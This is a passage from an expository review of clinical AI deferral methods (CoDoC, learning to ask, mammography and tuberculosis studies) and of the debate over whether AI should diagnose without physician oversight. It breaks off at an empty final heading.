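To learn when a clinician is right, the network needs a record of what she decided in each training case and what the true answer turned out to be. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, arguing that human errors tend to follow common patterns. *L2D-Clinical* (2026), which passes clinical texts to a large language model instead of a clinician, also needs labelled examples to train its rule and leaves open what to do where there are none.

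A hospital would need many cases to tell whether the handover does harm. Suppose it checks 200 of the model's unsure cases against verified answers and finds that its clinicians got 120 right. The 95% confidence interval around that 60% runs from about 53% to 67%. This includes the break-even point of 66%, so 200 cases would not be enough. That difficulty strengthens the practical case for a plain threshold.

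Some research on learning to defer doesn't use these records, and so doesn't compare the model with the clinician. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, trained 50 networks on the same diagnostic task and measured how much they disagreed. Another network used the 50 probabilities and two measures of uncertainty to either give a diagnosis or defer. To reach an F1 score of 0.96 for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, it deferred 36% of patients, while a version without the uncertainty measures deferred 69%. (F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct.) For heart attacks in discharge summaries, the figures were 38% and 55% at an F1 of 0.88.

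The system also did well on a task where a plain threshold on uncertainty was useless, predicting whether patients had other serious conditions. The networks often agreed on a wrong answer, but the system still raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.82 by deferring 49% of patients. These are gains in selective prediction, though, because the loss treats every deferral alike and the overall scores count every deferred patient as correctly diagnosed.

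### Replaying old screening decisions

Breast screening programmes have the records needed to apply the comparative rule, since they keep each radiologist's decision and later learn who had cancer. Researchers can test the rule on past cases by substituting the model's answer wherever the rule would have used it. This assumes that radiologists would read the deferred cases as they did the first time.

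Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, did this with German screening data. Their model classed mammograms with very low scores as normal and those with very high scores as suspicious, and left the rest to the radiologist, who did not see its output. On 82,851 examinations from two screening sites not used in training, the model alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. It found 84.6% of the cancers, compared with 87.2%, and correctly cleared 91.3% of healthy women, compared with 93.4%.

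The model and the radiologist together did better than the radiologist alone. Sensitivity, the share of cancers found, rose by 2.6 percentage points, and specificity, the share of healthy women cleared, rose by 1.0. The model correctly cleared 63% of examinations without a radiologist. Although it was less accurate than the radiologists overall, it could help them because it answered only where it was more accurate than they were. The data included only cancers that the screening programme had found, so the test leaves out those that appeared between screening rounds. Vara, the Berlin company where several of the researchers worked, paid for the study.

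Dvijotham and colleagues, most of them at Google, built CoDoC, a system that makes the comparison explicit. Manufacturers and regulators often forbid changes to an approved diagnostic model, so CoDoC leaves the model unchanged and learns only when to trust the model's score. For each past case, it needs the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis.

Suppose the model calls a mammogram suspicious. Handing it to a radiologist changes the result only if she calls it normal. That spares a healthy woman a false alarm, but misses a cancer if the woman has one. For a score z in this range, CoDoC calculates

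advantage(z) = (1 − λ) × P(z and "normal" | healthy) − λ × P(z and "normal" | cancer),

where "normal" is the radiologist's opinion and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on finding cancers. It defers if the advantage is zero or more. For example, say that 2% of healthy women have a score in some narrow range and a "normal" from the radiologist, as do 1% of women with cancer. With λ at 0.5 the advantage is 0.010 − 0.005 = 0.005, so the case goes to the radiologist. With λ at 0.8 it is 0.004 − 0.008 = −0.004, and the model's call stands. When the model calls a mammogram normal, the signs are reversed, because the radiologist can then only add a cancer found or a false alarm.

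Records of cancers are scarce, so estimates for a narrow range of scores are noisy, and many different thresholds can look equally good on past data. For one American data set, CoDoC had only 26 cancers to learn from. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, which helped with small data sets but made almost no difference with large ones.

The table gives sensitivity and then specificity for three comparisons in mammography.

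| Who receives deferred cases | Clinicians alone | Model alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, first reader | 62.7%, 92.8% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 64.4%, 96.5% |
| UK, two readers and an arbiter | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| US, single reader | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |

(Sensitivity is lower in the UK rows because they count cancers confirmed up to 39 months after the mammogram, while the US row counts only those confirmed within 120 days.)

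The first row is the closest real counterpart to the thousand cases. The model was better than the first reader on both measures, yet passing some cases to that reader substantially cut false alarms and left sensitivity about the same, with only about 15 human readings per 100 women. In the second row, CoDoC slightly improved on the UK's normal arrangement of two readers and an arbiter, while cutting readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The American result is less certain than it looks because the test set contained only about 30 cancers.

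CoDoC also deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the model was less accurate than the readers, even though CoDoC did not have the women's ages. It recovered much of the specificity that the model lost in this group but did not outperform the readers.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, extended CoDoC from yes-or-no questions to the five stages of liver fibrosis, from no scarring to cirrhosis. Of the 192 patients in the main test, the system deferred 36 to radiologists. For 23 of them, deferral gave a stage that matched the tissue sample or came closer to it. The same was true for 19 of 26 deferred patients at a second hospital and 3 of 4 at a third.

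The benefit looks larger in those counts than in the overall result. On the Obuchowski index, which resembles AUROC but works with ordered stages, the combined system scored 0.92, the model alone 0.90 and the radiologists 0.91. Zheng and colleagues report no significant improvement and suggest that the test sets may have been too small. The count of 23 patients helped also does not subtract any patients whose stage moved further from the truth, so it is not a net gain. The system's choice of which cases to keep has better support. On the 156 patients it did not defer, the model scored 0.92 and the radiologists 0.87.

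### When neither choice helps

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested deferral on chest X-rays that screening centres in Dhaka had taken of 23,954 people, each of whom also had a sputum test for tuberculosis. Five commercial models and a group of radiologists had read the X-rays, and all five models beat the radiologists. CoDoC still raised specificity for three of the models, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but required about one human reading for every three or four people. It did not improve on the two strongest models.

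The team then tested whether a better rule would have helped. They let CoDoC defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the test cases, which gave it an unfair advantage. Even so, the two strongest models gained almost nothing. Dvijotham and colleagues cite this as evidence that complementarity is sometimes absent, but the test supports a narrower conclusion because it covers only rules that use the model's confidence score. The radiologists may still have been right on some cases those models got wrong, even if the scores could not be used to identify those cases.

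How much a handover could improve accuracy depends on how often the model and the clinician make the same mistakes. The model that gets 900 of 1,000 cases right makes 100 errors, and the clinician who gets 800 right makes 200. If her errors include all of the model's, no way of choosing between the two can improve on the model alone. If none of their errors coincide, a perfect choice would get all 1,000 cases right. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) propose a framework that sorts tasks by how accurate the clinician and the model are relative to each other and by how much their errors overlap.

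Deferring cases to clinicians helps in tasks like German mammography, where the model and the radiologists were close in accuracy but erred on different women. It gains almost nothing when the model is far more accurate and the clinician would also make most of the model's remaining errors. Even when their errors differ, deferral helps only if something about the case indicates in advance which of the two is likely to be wrong.

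Whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right can also change during a single consultation. *DoC* (2026) describes a model that follows a conversation with an emergency patient and decides when it has heard enough to commit to a diagnosis. It was tested on 60 dialogues against one clinician, a certified emergency medical technician. After 30% of the conversation, the model was right in 70.0% of dialogues and the clinician in 61.7%. After the whole conversation, the model was right in 80.0% and the clinician in 90.0%. Two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, were also more accurate than the clinician early on. The model and the clinician differed by only five or six dialogues, and only one clinician was tested, so this is weak evidence. It suggests, though, that a rule based on who is more accurate at the end of a consultation could pick the wrong one at the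 start.

### Asking for input instead of handing over

Every method so far chooses between two finished answers, so the information behind the other answer goes unused. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how this can lose accuracy. Suppose there are four possible diagnoses. The vital signs, which the model sees, narrow them to two. The patient's own account, which only the doctor hears, narrows them to a different pair that shares one diagnosis with the first. The model and the doctor each guess between two candidates and are right half the time. Any deferral rule that works from the vital signs is also right half the time, because it can only choose between their guesses. If the doctor instead tells the model what the patient said, the model can pick the one diagnosis that fits both facts and is always right.

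In their method, learning to ask, one model answers from the patient's data and a second answers from the same data plus the doctor's input, which can be a diagnosis, a degree of certainty, a test result or a full report. The hospital limits how often the doctor is consulted, for example to at most 20% of cases. They prove that the best rule is to estimate how much the doctor's input would reduce the expected error on each case and to ask only where the reduction is largest, up to that limit. Ordinary deferral is the special case in which the second model repeats the doctor's diagnosis.

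Pugnana and colleagues note that most research on learning to defer sets no penalty for asking the expert, an omission that a budget also corrects. A model trained without a penalty can rely on the expert and fail to learn its own cases well. In one of their experiments, a penalty of 0.2 per deferral raised the accuracy of ordinary learning to defer by about 3 percentage points when the model had to answer 80% or 90% of the cases itself.

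On real images, the advantage of asking over deferral depended on what information the doctors supplied. Pugnana and colleagues used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each read by at least three physicians for four kinds of abnormality, and simulated a single expert by drawing at random from those readings. When this expert said only whether the patient was healthy, learning to ask did no better than deferral, and both barely beat the expert alone. When the model received the share of physicians who had reported each abnormality, learning to ask did up to about 5 percentage points better than deferral.

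That second comparison favours asking, because the shares pool several physicians' opinions, while the deferral method got one simulated reader's answer. The saving in labour was also small. The 5-point advantage came when the model answered only 10% of the cases without input, and the combination beat both the expert alone and the model alone only when experts were consulted on at least 95% of the images.

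## The view that a model better than clinicians should decide alone

Learning to defer and learning to ask both keep a clinician involved because she may know something the model does not. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, in their JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (August 2026), argue that in much of medicine her involvement will soon make care worse. They claim that when AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together, so adding a human to correct its errors tends to lower accuracy.

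The claim covers only cognitive work, so it leaves out surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures. Emanuel and colleagues name five tasks at which they think language models already rival or outperform licensed physicians:

- getting the relevant information from patients
- listing the possible diagnoses
- choosing diagnostic tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

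epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) exempts radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. For the five tasks, it forecasts that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for real use in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030", though it acknowledges that regulation, liability and payment all still assume a supervising human.

Two of the four authors have a commercial interest in the outcome. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which provides primary care online, and that Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI. Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House adviser on health policy.

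### Why a reviewer can make a good model worse

Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, quotes Emanuel explaining how supervision could backfire. If AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it has very few mistakes to find and many chances to introduce new ones.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of a model's wrong answers but also replaces 5% of its right answers with wrong ones. At these invented rates, the results for 1,000 cases are as follows.

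| Model's accuracy | Errors she corrects | Errors she introduces | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 40 | +40 |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| 98% | 8 | 49 | −41 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. Her corrections do as much good as harm when the model is about 89% accurate, and more harm than good above that. This result assumes that the 5% stays fixed, but a doctor who learned that the model was right 98% of the time might overrule it less often, and her review would then do less harm.

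Emanuel and colleagues doubt that doctors would adjust in this way. According to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026), they cite "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This aversion appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts.

Their other reason is that doctors who rely on AI may lose the skill to supervise it. The main evidence is a study of colonoscopies. After clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study covered only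 19 doctors. The loss of skill is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it.

The essay also draws an analogy with chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers. But this history suggests that for some years humans could still improve the play of a machine that no human could beat. If medicine follows chess, AI may overtake doctors years before they stop being useful to it.

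### Physicians, physicians with AI, and AI alone

To test the claim, a study has to measure physicians alone, physicians with the model, and the model alone. Four trials with language models did this.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians up to six diagnostic cases and let half of the physicians use GPT-4. A second trial by Goh's group, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, used the same design with 92 physicians and five cases about how to manage a patient. McDuff and colleagues (2025) gave 20 internists a set of 302 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and used a version of Google's PaLM 2 as the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 physicians work with a customised GPT-4 that analysed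 each case separately from the physician and then listed where the two agreed and disagreed.

The figures for the second and third trials come from *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in *Nature Medicine* with a table of such studies.

| Trial | Measure | Physicians | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh 2024 | Diagnostic reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
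| Goh 2025 | Management reasoning score | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff 2025 | Right diagnosis in top ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Everett 2026 | Diagnostic reasoning score | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |

(Everett and colleagues give 90% for AI alone in their abstract. The 87% is the mean, which is the right figure to set beside the other means in that row.)

AI alone has the highest score in every row, so these trials do not support the common assumption that a doctor with AI must outperform AI alone. It is less clear whether the doctor lowers the AI's performance. In the management trial, the scores for AI alone and a doctor with AI differ by less than a percentage point, and in Everett and colleagues' trial the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that the doctor lowers performance comes from the other two trials, mostly from the 16-point gap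 in the first.

That gap is based on very little data from the model, which went through the six cases three times. Its advantage over physicians without AI has a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 30 points. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps, so the score isn't the share of diagnoses that were correct, and a physician who reached the right answer but wrote little about it would lose marks. Goh and colleagues warn against reading the result as support for diagnosis by AI without a physician's oversight. Physicians had selected and summarised the cases, so the model didn't have to interview a patient or decide what was worth recording.

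Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the earlier trial, and both the unaided physicians and the AI alone did about as well as before. But physicians with AI scored 82% to 85% instead of 76%. The redesigned tool is the obvious explanation, but the physicians also differed, since 16% used language models weekly in the 2024 trial and 39% used generative AI weekly in the later one. Either way, a good part of the 16-point gap seems to come from how physicians used the model, which training or better software could fix. The first trial can't settle this because, as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, it did not test why physicians failed to gain from GPT-4.

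Help from AI also fails sometimes. When physicians in Everett's trial answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Smaller comparisons have mixed results. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, AI alone scored 33.80 on five cases and physicians with AI scored 33.62, a difference well within chance. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care, giving a score of 4 or more to about 85% of the AI drafts that physicians had revised, 65% of texts by physicians alone and 53% of texts by AI alone. Writing an explanation is a different kind of task from choosing a diagnosis, and this difference also matters in larger collections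 of studies.

### How far ahead the models are

The argument also depends on AI alone being consistently better than physicians. Two studies from 2026 are among the strongest evidence for this, and the *Nature Medicine* table summarises both.

Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 in six experiments. It scored 89% on management reasoning, compared with 34% for physicians, and 97% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74%. In the most realistic experiment, the model and physicians gave second opinions on 76 real emergency patients, using what was known when the patients arrived. The model's diagnosis was exactly or nearly right in 67.1% of cases and the physicians' in 55.3%, a difference of about nine patients. The model worked only from text, without images or a physical exam. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) concludes that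 such models should serve as an aid to physicians until someone has validated them prospectively, on patients whose outcomes aren't yet known.

Ferber and colleagues gave GPT-4o and o1-preview access to a simulated hospital record system and had them work up 574 past emergency cases covering eight diagnoses. On the 311 cases that ten physicians also attempted, the AI was right in 87.8% and the physicians in 78.1%. The AI also requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3% for the physicians. A program generated the patients' side of the conversation from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay, when they usually know the diagnosis. The simulated patients may therefore have given more helpful answers than real ones would.

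Other evidence in the essay is closer to real care. Emanuel and colleagues cite 461 real cases in which an AI system at Cedars-Sinai gave the best treatment recommendation 77.1% of the time and physicians did so 67.1% of the time. They also cite a randomized trial in type 2 diabetes, in which patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Unlike most of the other studies, the trial measured a result in patients, but it concerned one narrow, repetitive decision.

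Not every comparison favours AI. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies and, according to *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries*, found models as accurate as non-expert physicians but 15.8 percentage points less accurate than experts. Emanuel and colleagues set this analysis aside because 80 of the 83 studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable, since newer models are much better, but their essay also relies on old models. Its most striking three-way result comes from GPT-4, and most of the systems behind its general claim about humans and AI are old too.

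The gap between physicians and experts in Takita's analysis also matters for deferral, because most of the physicians in these comparisons were generalists and a hospital could send its hard cases to a specialist instead. A model that is more accurate than the average internist may still be less accurate than a cardiologist on the heart patients for whom its confidence is low.

### What the pooled experiments found

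Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) provide the main evidence for the general claim in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, at least 20 of them in medicine, and compared each human-AI pair with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. They express differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that results on different scales can be combined.

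On average, the pairs did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.23). The split that Emanuel and colleagues rely on is this one:

| Who did better alone | Pair compared with the better of the two | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

One group of experiments in the pool shows the pattern, using the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the AI.

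This explanation is more specific than a general tendency of humans to make good machines perform worse. It implies that a doctor could still improve the decisions of a model that is better than she is, provided she can recognise its mistakes. It also implies that her own ability on the task matters, so the result again depends on what kind of doctor receives the case.

The kind of task also mattered. Human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose from fixed options (g = −0.27), and perhaps better when they created something open-ended (g = 0.19, though the confidence interval includes zero). This fits the finding that physicians improved the end-of-life explanations by revising them.

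Margondai and colleagues object that most of these experiments used simple classifiers rather than modern language models. A recent update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, addresses much of that objection. It covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier pool, and got a similar result. Human-AI pairs did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effects, because most studies didn't test the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

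Both analyses compare the human-AI pair with whichever party scored better alone. This makes the pair look slightly worse than it is, because the higher of two noisy scores is more likely to be an overestimate. The bias is unlikely to explain a gap as large as −0.54, but it could matter where the human and the AI perform similarly.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed all 74 papers in the original pool and attributes the poor average result to experiments that paid too little attention to human learning. A person who uses a new system for an hour has little chance to learn where it goes wrong. A doctor who works with the same model for a year might do better, although she might also start to follow it without thinking.

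The clinical literature supports a milder version of the claim, that adding a physician often fails to improve on the model's performance. Emanuel and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that the same review found that AI usually improved clinicians' performance, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, also found that physicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone, and called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. These results don't show that adding a physician usually makes performance worse than the model's alone.

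### Advice on every case is not deferral

Almost all of this evidence comes from an arrangement different from the one deferral proposes. In the trials, physicians in the AI group could consult the model on every case and always gave the final answer. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024, a human likewise made the decision after seeing the AI's input. This arrangement is also the norm in the wider field. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies by Strong, Rogers and colleagues, defines collaboration as AI informing a human's decision or drafting something for a human to check and sign.

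With selective deferral, the doctor never sees the answers the model is confident about, so she cannot overrule them. The earlier model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, including 132 of the 200 it is unsure about. If the reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 5% of right answers checks every case, the total falls to 895. If she checks only the 200 uncertain cases, she corrects about 27 errors and introduces about 7, so the total rises to about 920.

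The clinician may do worse on hard cases. If she corrected 30% of the errors among the 200 cases but changed 20% of the right answers to wrong ones, the total would fall to about 894. The JAMA argument would then apply to deferral too.

The comparison of accuracy therefore carries over to deferral, applied to the deferred cases. Under the comparative rule, a model that is more accurate than clinicians on every case never defers. So the view of Emanuel and colleagues is the extreme case of the second view, in which the comparison always favors the model. An average score cannot establish that the model is more accurate on every case.

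In tests of CoDoC, deferral helped in British mammography even though the model was better than the first reader, but it brought almost no improvement with the two strongest tuberculosis models. Emanuel and colleagues would predict the tuberculosis result.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that only three of the 106 experiments divided up the work in advance. In those three, the pairs did slightly better than the better of the human and the AI alone (g = 0.22), but the interval (−0.42 to 0.87) is consistent with either a gain or a loss. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results for the pair, but the researchers call that analysis exploratory, and the studies that divided the work may differ from the rest in other ways. Many of them also split a task into parts, whereas deferral assigns whole cases.

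In the 52-study review, however, clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the two worked in sequence, with one handing over to the other. If this holds for deferred cases, a clinician should receive the model's reasoning along with the case. But that reasoning can also mislead her, or she can dismiss it when it is right.

A trial could test this directly by letting the model answer every case, recording its confidence, and having clinicians answer the cases where its confidence was lowest, without telling them which those were. If the model were still more accurate on those cases, adding a clinician would need a justification other than accuracy. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the American Medical Association offers one: physicians have to stay in the loop because medicine is care for people.

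### Systems that already decide alone

Some products already make decisions without a clinician and refer the remaining cases to one. IDx-DR, which US regulators have authorised, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist reading the image. It refers patients with signs of disease to an eye doctor because they need an examination and perhaps treatment, not because its result is uncertain. Staff still take the photographs, and physicians act on the result.

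To judge a product like this, a hospital would need to know how many healthy patients the software refers and how many of the patients it clears have the disease, because no specialist looks at the cleared patients' images.

STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* describes a newer case, a chatbot from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions. The company also offers an "AI doctor" that suggests diagnoses and sometimes refers users to a video visit with a physician. A renewal that looks easy can be a hard decision, for example if the patient has developed kidney disease since the last prescription. Even a well-calibrated chatbot can escalate such a case only if it asks the right question or has access to the right record.

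The German mammography study showed that a model doesn't have to be better than clinicians overall to decide some cases alone. It replayed past decisions, so it did not test what happens when women and radiologists know that software is clearing most of the scans. But it is better evidence for letting AI decide alone than a comparison of GPT-4 with internists on six written cases, because it measured errors among the patients no radiologist would have seen.

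## The view that a physician must stay responsible for the decision

Some physicians would object to software clearing most mammograms, even if it missed fewer cancers than radiologists do, because no physician would have decided that those women were healthy. The American Medical Association, the largest physicians' group in the United States, adopted policies in June 2026 under which AI should be an assistive tool and, in its words, "not an autonomous decision-maker". The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, already held a similar position. Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues (2024) wrote for the college in *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* that AI should support clinicians' decisions, not replace them.

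People who hold this view can accept that models are accurate. Physicians Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argued in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026 that doctors should welcome AI's growing accuracy and still take responsibility for what happens to each patient. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes them describing the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows".

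Supporters give several reasons for keeping the physician responsible, but those reasons don't all support the same deferral rule. A hospital that accepted all of them would still have to choose a rule.

### Someone must answer for the outcome

Parsons and Rodman point out that guidelines and trials reflect the populations researchers studied, and that real patients often differ from them. Good care therefore often departs from the technically correct answer, and someone must take responsibility when it does. They also think responsibility changes the decision. A clinician who will answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. If she expects to see the patient again, she also considers which choices would preserve their relationship should things go badly.

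A personal stake could plausibly improve a doctor's decisions, but this needs evidence, since a doctor who fears a lawsuit may also order tests that the patient doesn't need. The claim that someone must answer for a decision afterwards is harder to dispute, but a hospital or a manufacturer could do that, as when a faulty drug injures a patient.

If a physician must answer personally for each decision, then a physician must sign off on every case, whether the model is 60% or 99% confident in its answer. A model that would otherwise decide 800 of 1,000 cases and defer 200 would have to defer all 1,000, and most of the time saved by selective deferral would be lost.

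A narrower version of this view reserves only certain decisions for physicians. *Beyond the Exam* proposes "ethical redlines", areas of clinical decision-making that stay under human authority however capable an AI system has proved to be. For example, a hospital might let a model rule out eye disease from a photograph but require a physician to make any decision to withdraw life support.

The AMA's policies differ on how much a model may do alone. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that under the summer 2026 policy, clinical AI should work within a physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician. In October the association published a framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks themselves. Kallur's summary, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, is that an AI system's clinical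 authority should be "earned through evidence" and can change as the evidence does. Under the framework, health care providers should define what the system may do and what "human or institutional oversight" it needs. That wording leaves room for a model to decide some cases alone.

The October framework also assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. On that principle, a physician could hardly be accountable for an answer that the model released without her seeing it, but the people who chose the model and set the threshold would be. Hospital laboratories already have a similar arrangement, in which a director is accountable for thousands of results that she never checks individually. Selective deferral can therefore meet the demand for accountability, as long as a named person is accountable for the threshold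 and for errors in the answers it lets through.

The AMA insists that physicians stay accountable, but it has also tried to limit their liability. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes a framework that splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the association's delegates went further in November. They want laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, and they want vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

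These demands conflict less than they seem to. A doctor who could be sued for disagreeing with software has a reason to follow it, so protecting her from such suits makes her judgment more independent. The harder case is a physician who follows wrong advice from a product that works as specified. A model can stay within its allowed error rate and still give some wrong answers, and it is not obvious that any of them would count as a defect.

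### The right treatment depends on the patient

Parsons and Rodman's other main argument is that the choice of treatment often has no single correct answer. In an essay republished by NDTV, Parsons describes two 68-year-old men, Marcus and Tomás, with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Each can have surgery or radiation now, with a risk of incontinence and sexual side effects, or have regular tests and treat the cancer only if it grows. Parsons cites a 15-year study in which fewer than 3 in 100 men died of the cancer whichever option they chose, though it spread about twice as often in the men who waited.

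Marcus is otherwise healthy and can't bear to live with an untreated cancer, so he chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, which is the more immediate threat to his life, and he has watched a friend come out of radiation diminished. His doctor recommends monitoring.

Accurate predictions don't settle the choice between treating a cancer and monitoring it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose treatment leaves 30 in 100 men with lasting side effects, and the cancer spreads in 5 in 100 treated men and 10 in 100 monitored men. If a man considers spread k times as bad as the side effects, the expected loss per 100 men is 30 + 5k with treatment and 10k with monitoring. Treatment is better for him if k is above 6, so he should be treated if his k is 10 (80 against 100) but wait if it is 4 (50 against 40). More accurate probabilities would not determine k, which has to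 come from the patient.

A confidence threshold is the wrong way to decide when to defer this kind of question. A model might assign 99% probability to the diagnosis and also give "monitor" a very high score because experts usually prefer it for such tumours. The argument instead supports deferring by type of question. The model could answer whether the biopsy shows cancer, but a person would make any choice that trades one harm against another, however confident the model was.

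It also limits what tests of management reasoning can show. OpenAI's o1 far outscored physicians on such a test, but the graders marked written answers about paper cases. The score can show that an answer covered the sensible options, but not whether a real patient would have been content with the option chosen.

The values argument does not establish that deferred cases must go to a physician. Only Marcus can judge what he can bear, and somebody has to help him work it out. Prasad makes a similar point about comforting patients in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, saying that a nurse or a palliative care doctor can often do it as well as an oncologist. Tomás's doctor has the advantage of having treated him for years, but a hospital doctor who picks his case from a queue would have to ask about his priorities, and a model could ask too.

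### What the physician sees

A physician in the room may notice something missing from the record, such as how the patient looks. Parsons gives the examples of a recent trip abroad and an unusual exposure at work, either of which can point to a different diagnosis.

Suppose 100 patients have the same reassuring chart. Of these, 95 are recovering and 5 are getting worse, and a doctor could tell which are which from their colour and breathing. A model that uses only the chart predicts "recovering" with 95% confidence for all of them. It is perfectly calibrated, and with a confidence threshold of 0.9 it answers for every patient instead of deferring to a doctor, so five of its answers are wrong. No threshold would pick out those five patients, because their charts are the same as everyone else's.

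This supports having someone examine the patient before the model decides, at least for questions where an examination often changes the answer. That person could then make the decision or, as in learning to ask, pass the findings to the model. Unlike the argument about accountability, this argument depends on what the model can observe. It is weaker if the model can question the patient or use a camera, and it is weak where the doctor works from the same image or report as the model.

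### Better test results and better health

Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician, objects to the evidence behind the JAMA essay's prediction that AI alone will give better care. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he draws on decades of research on hospital quality, which distinguishes processes, such as following a guideline, from outcomes, such as whether the patient recovers. Hospitals have widely adopted some process measures despite weak evidence that they help patients. He thinks AI research risks the same mistake, because many studies score single tasks, such as choosing a test, often with simulated patients.

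His example is a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics. Decision support from a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but it did not affect treatment failure, the main clinical outcome. The trial supports his point about processes, but it provides little evidence about autonomous AI because clinicians still made the decisions.

Ranji's argument justifies keeping physicians in charge of each task until trials of that task have compared the alternatives on patients' health, safety and experience. If AI alone did better in those trials, the argument would no longer justify keeping the physician in charge. The argument also applies to deferral, because the main tests of CoDoC and StratCP used past cases and so don't show that patients fare better when a model hands over its uncertain cases.

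### Signing off on errors nobody notices

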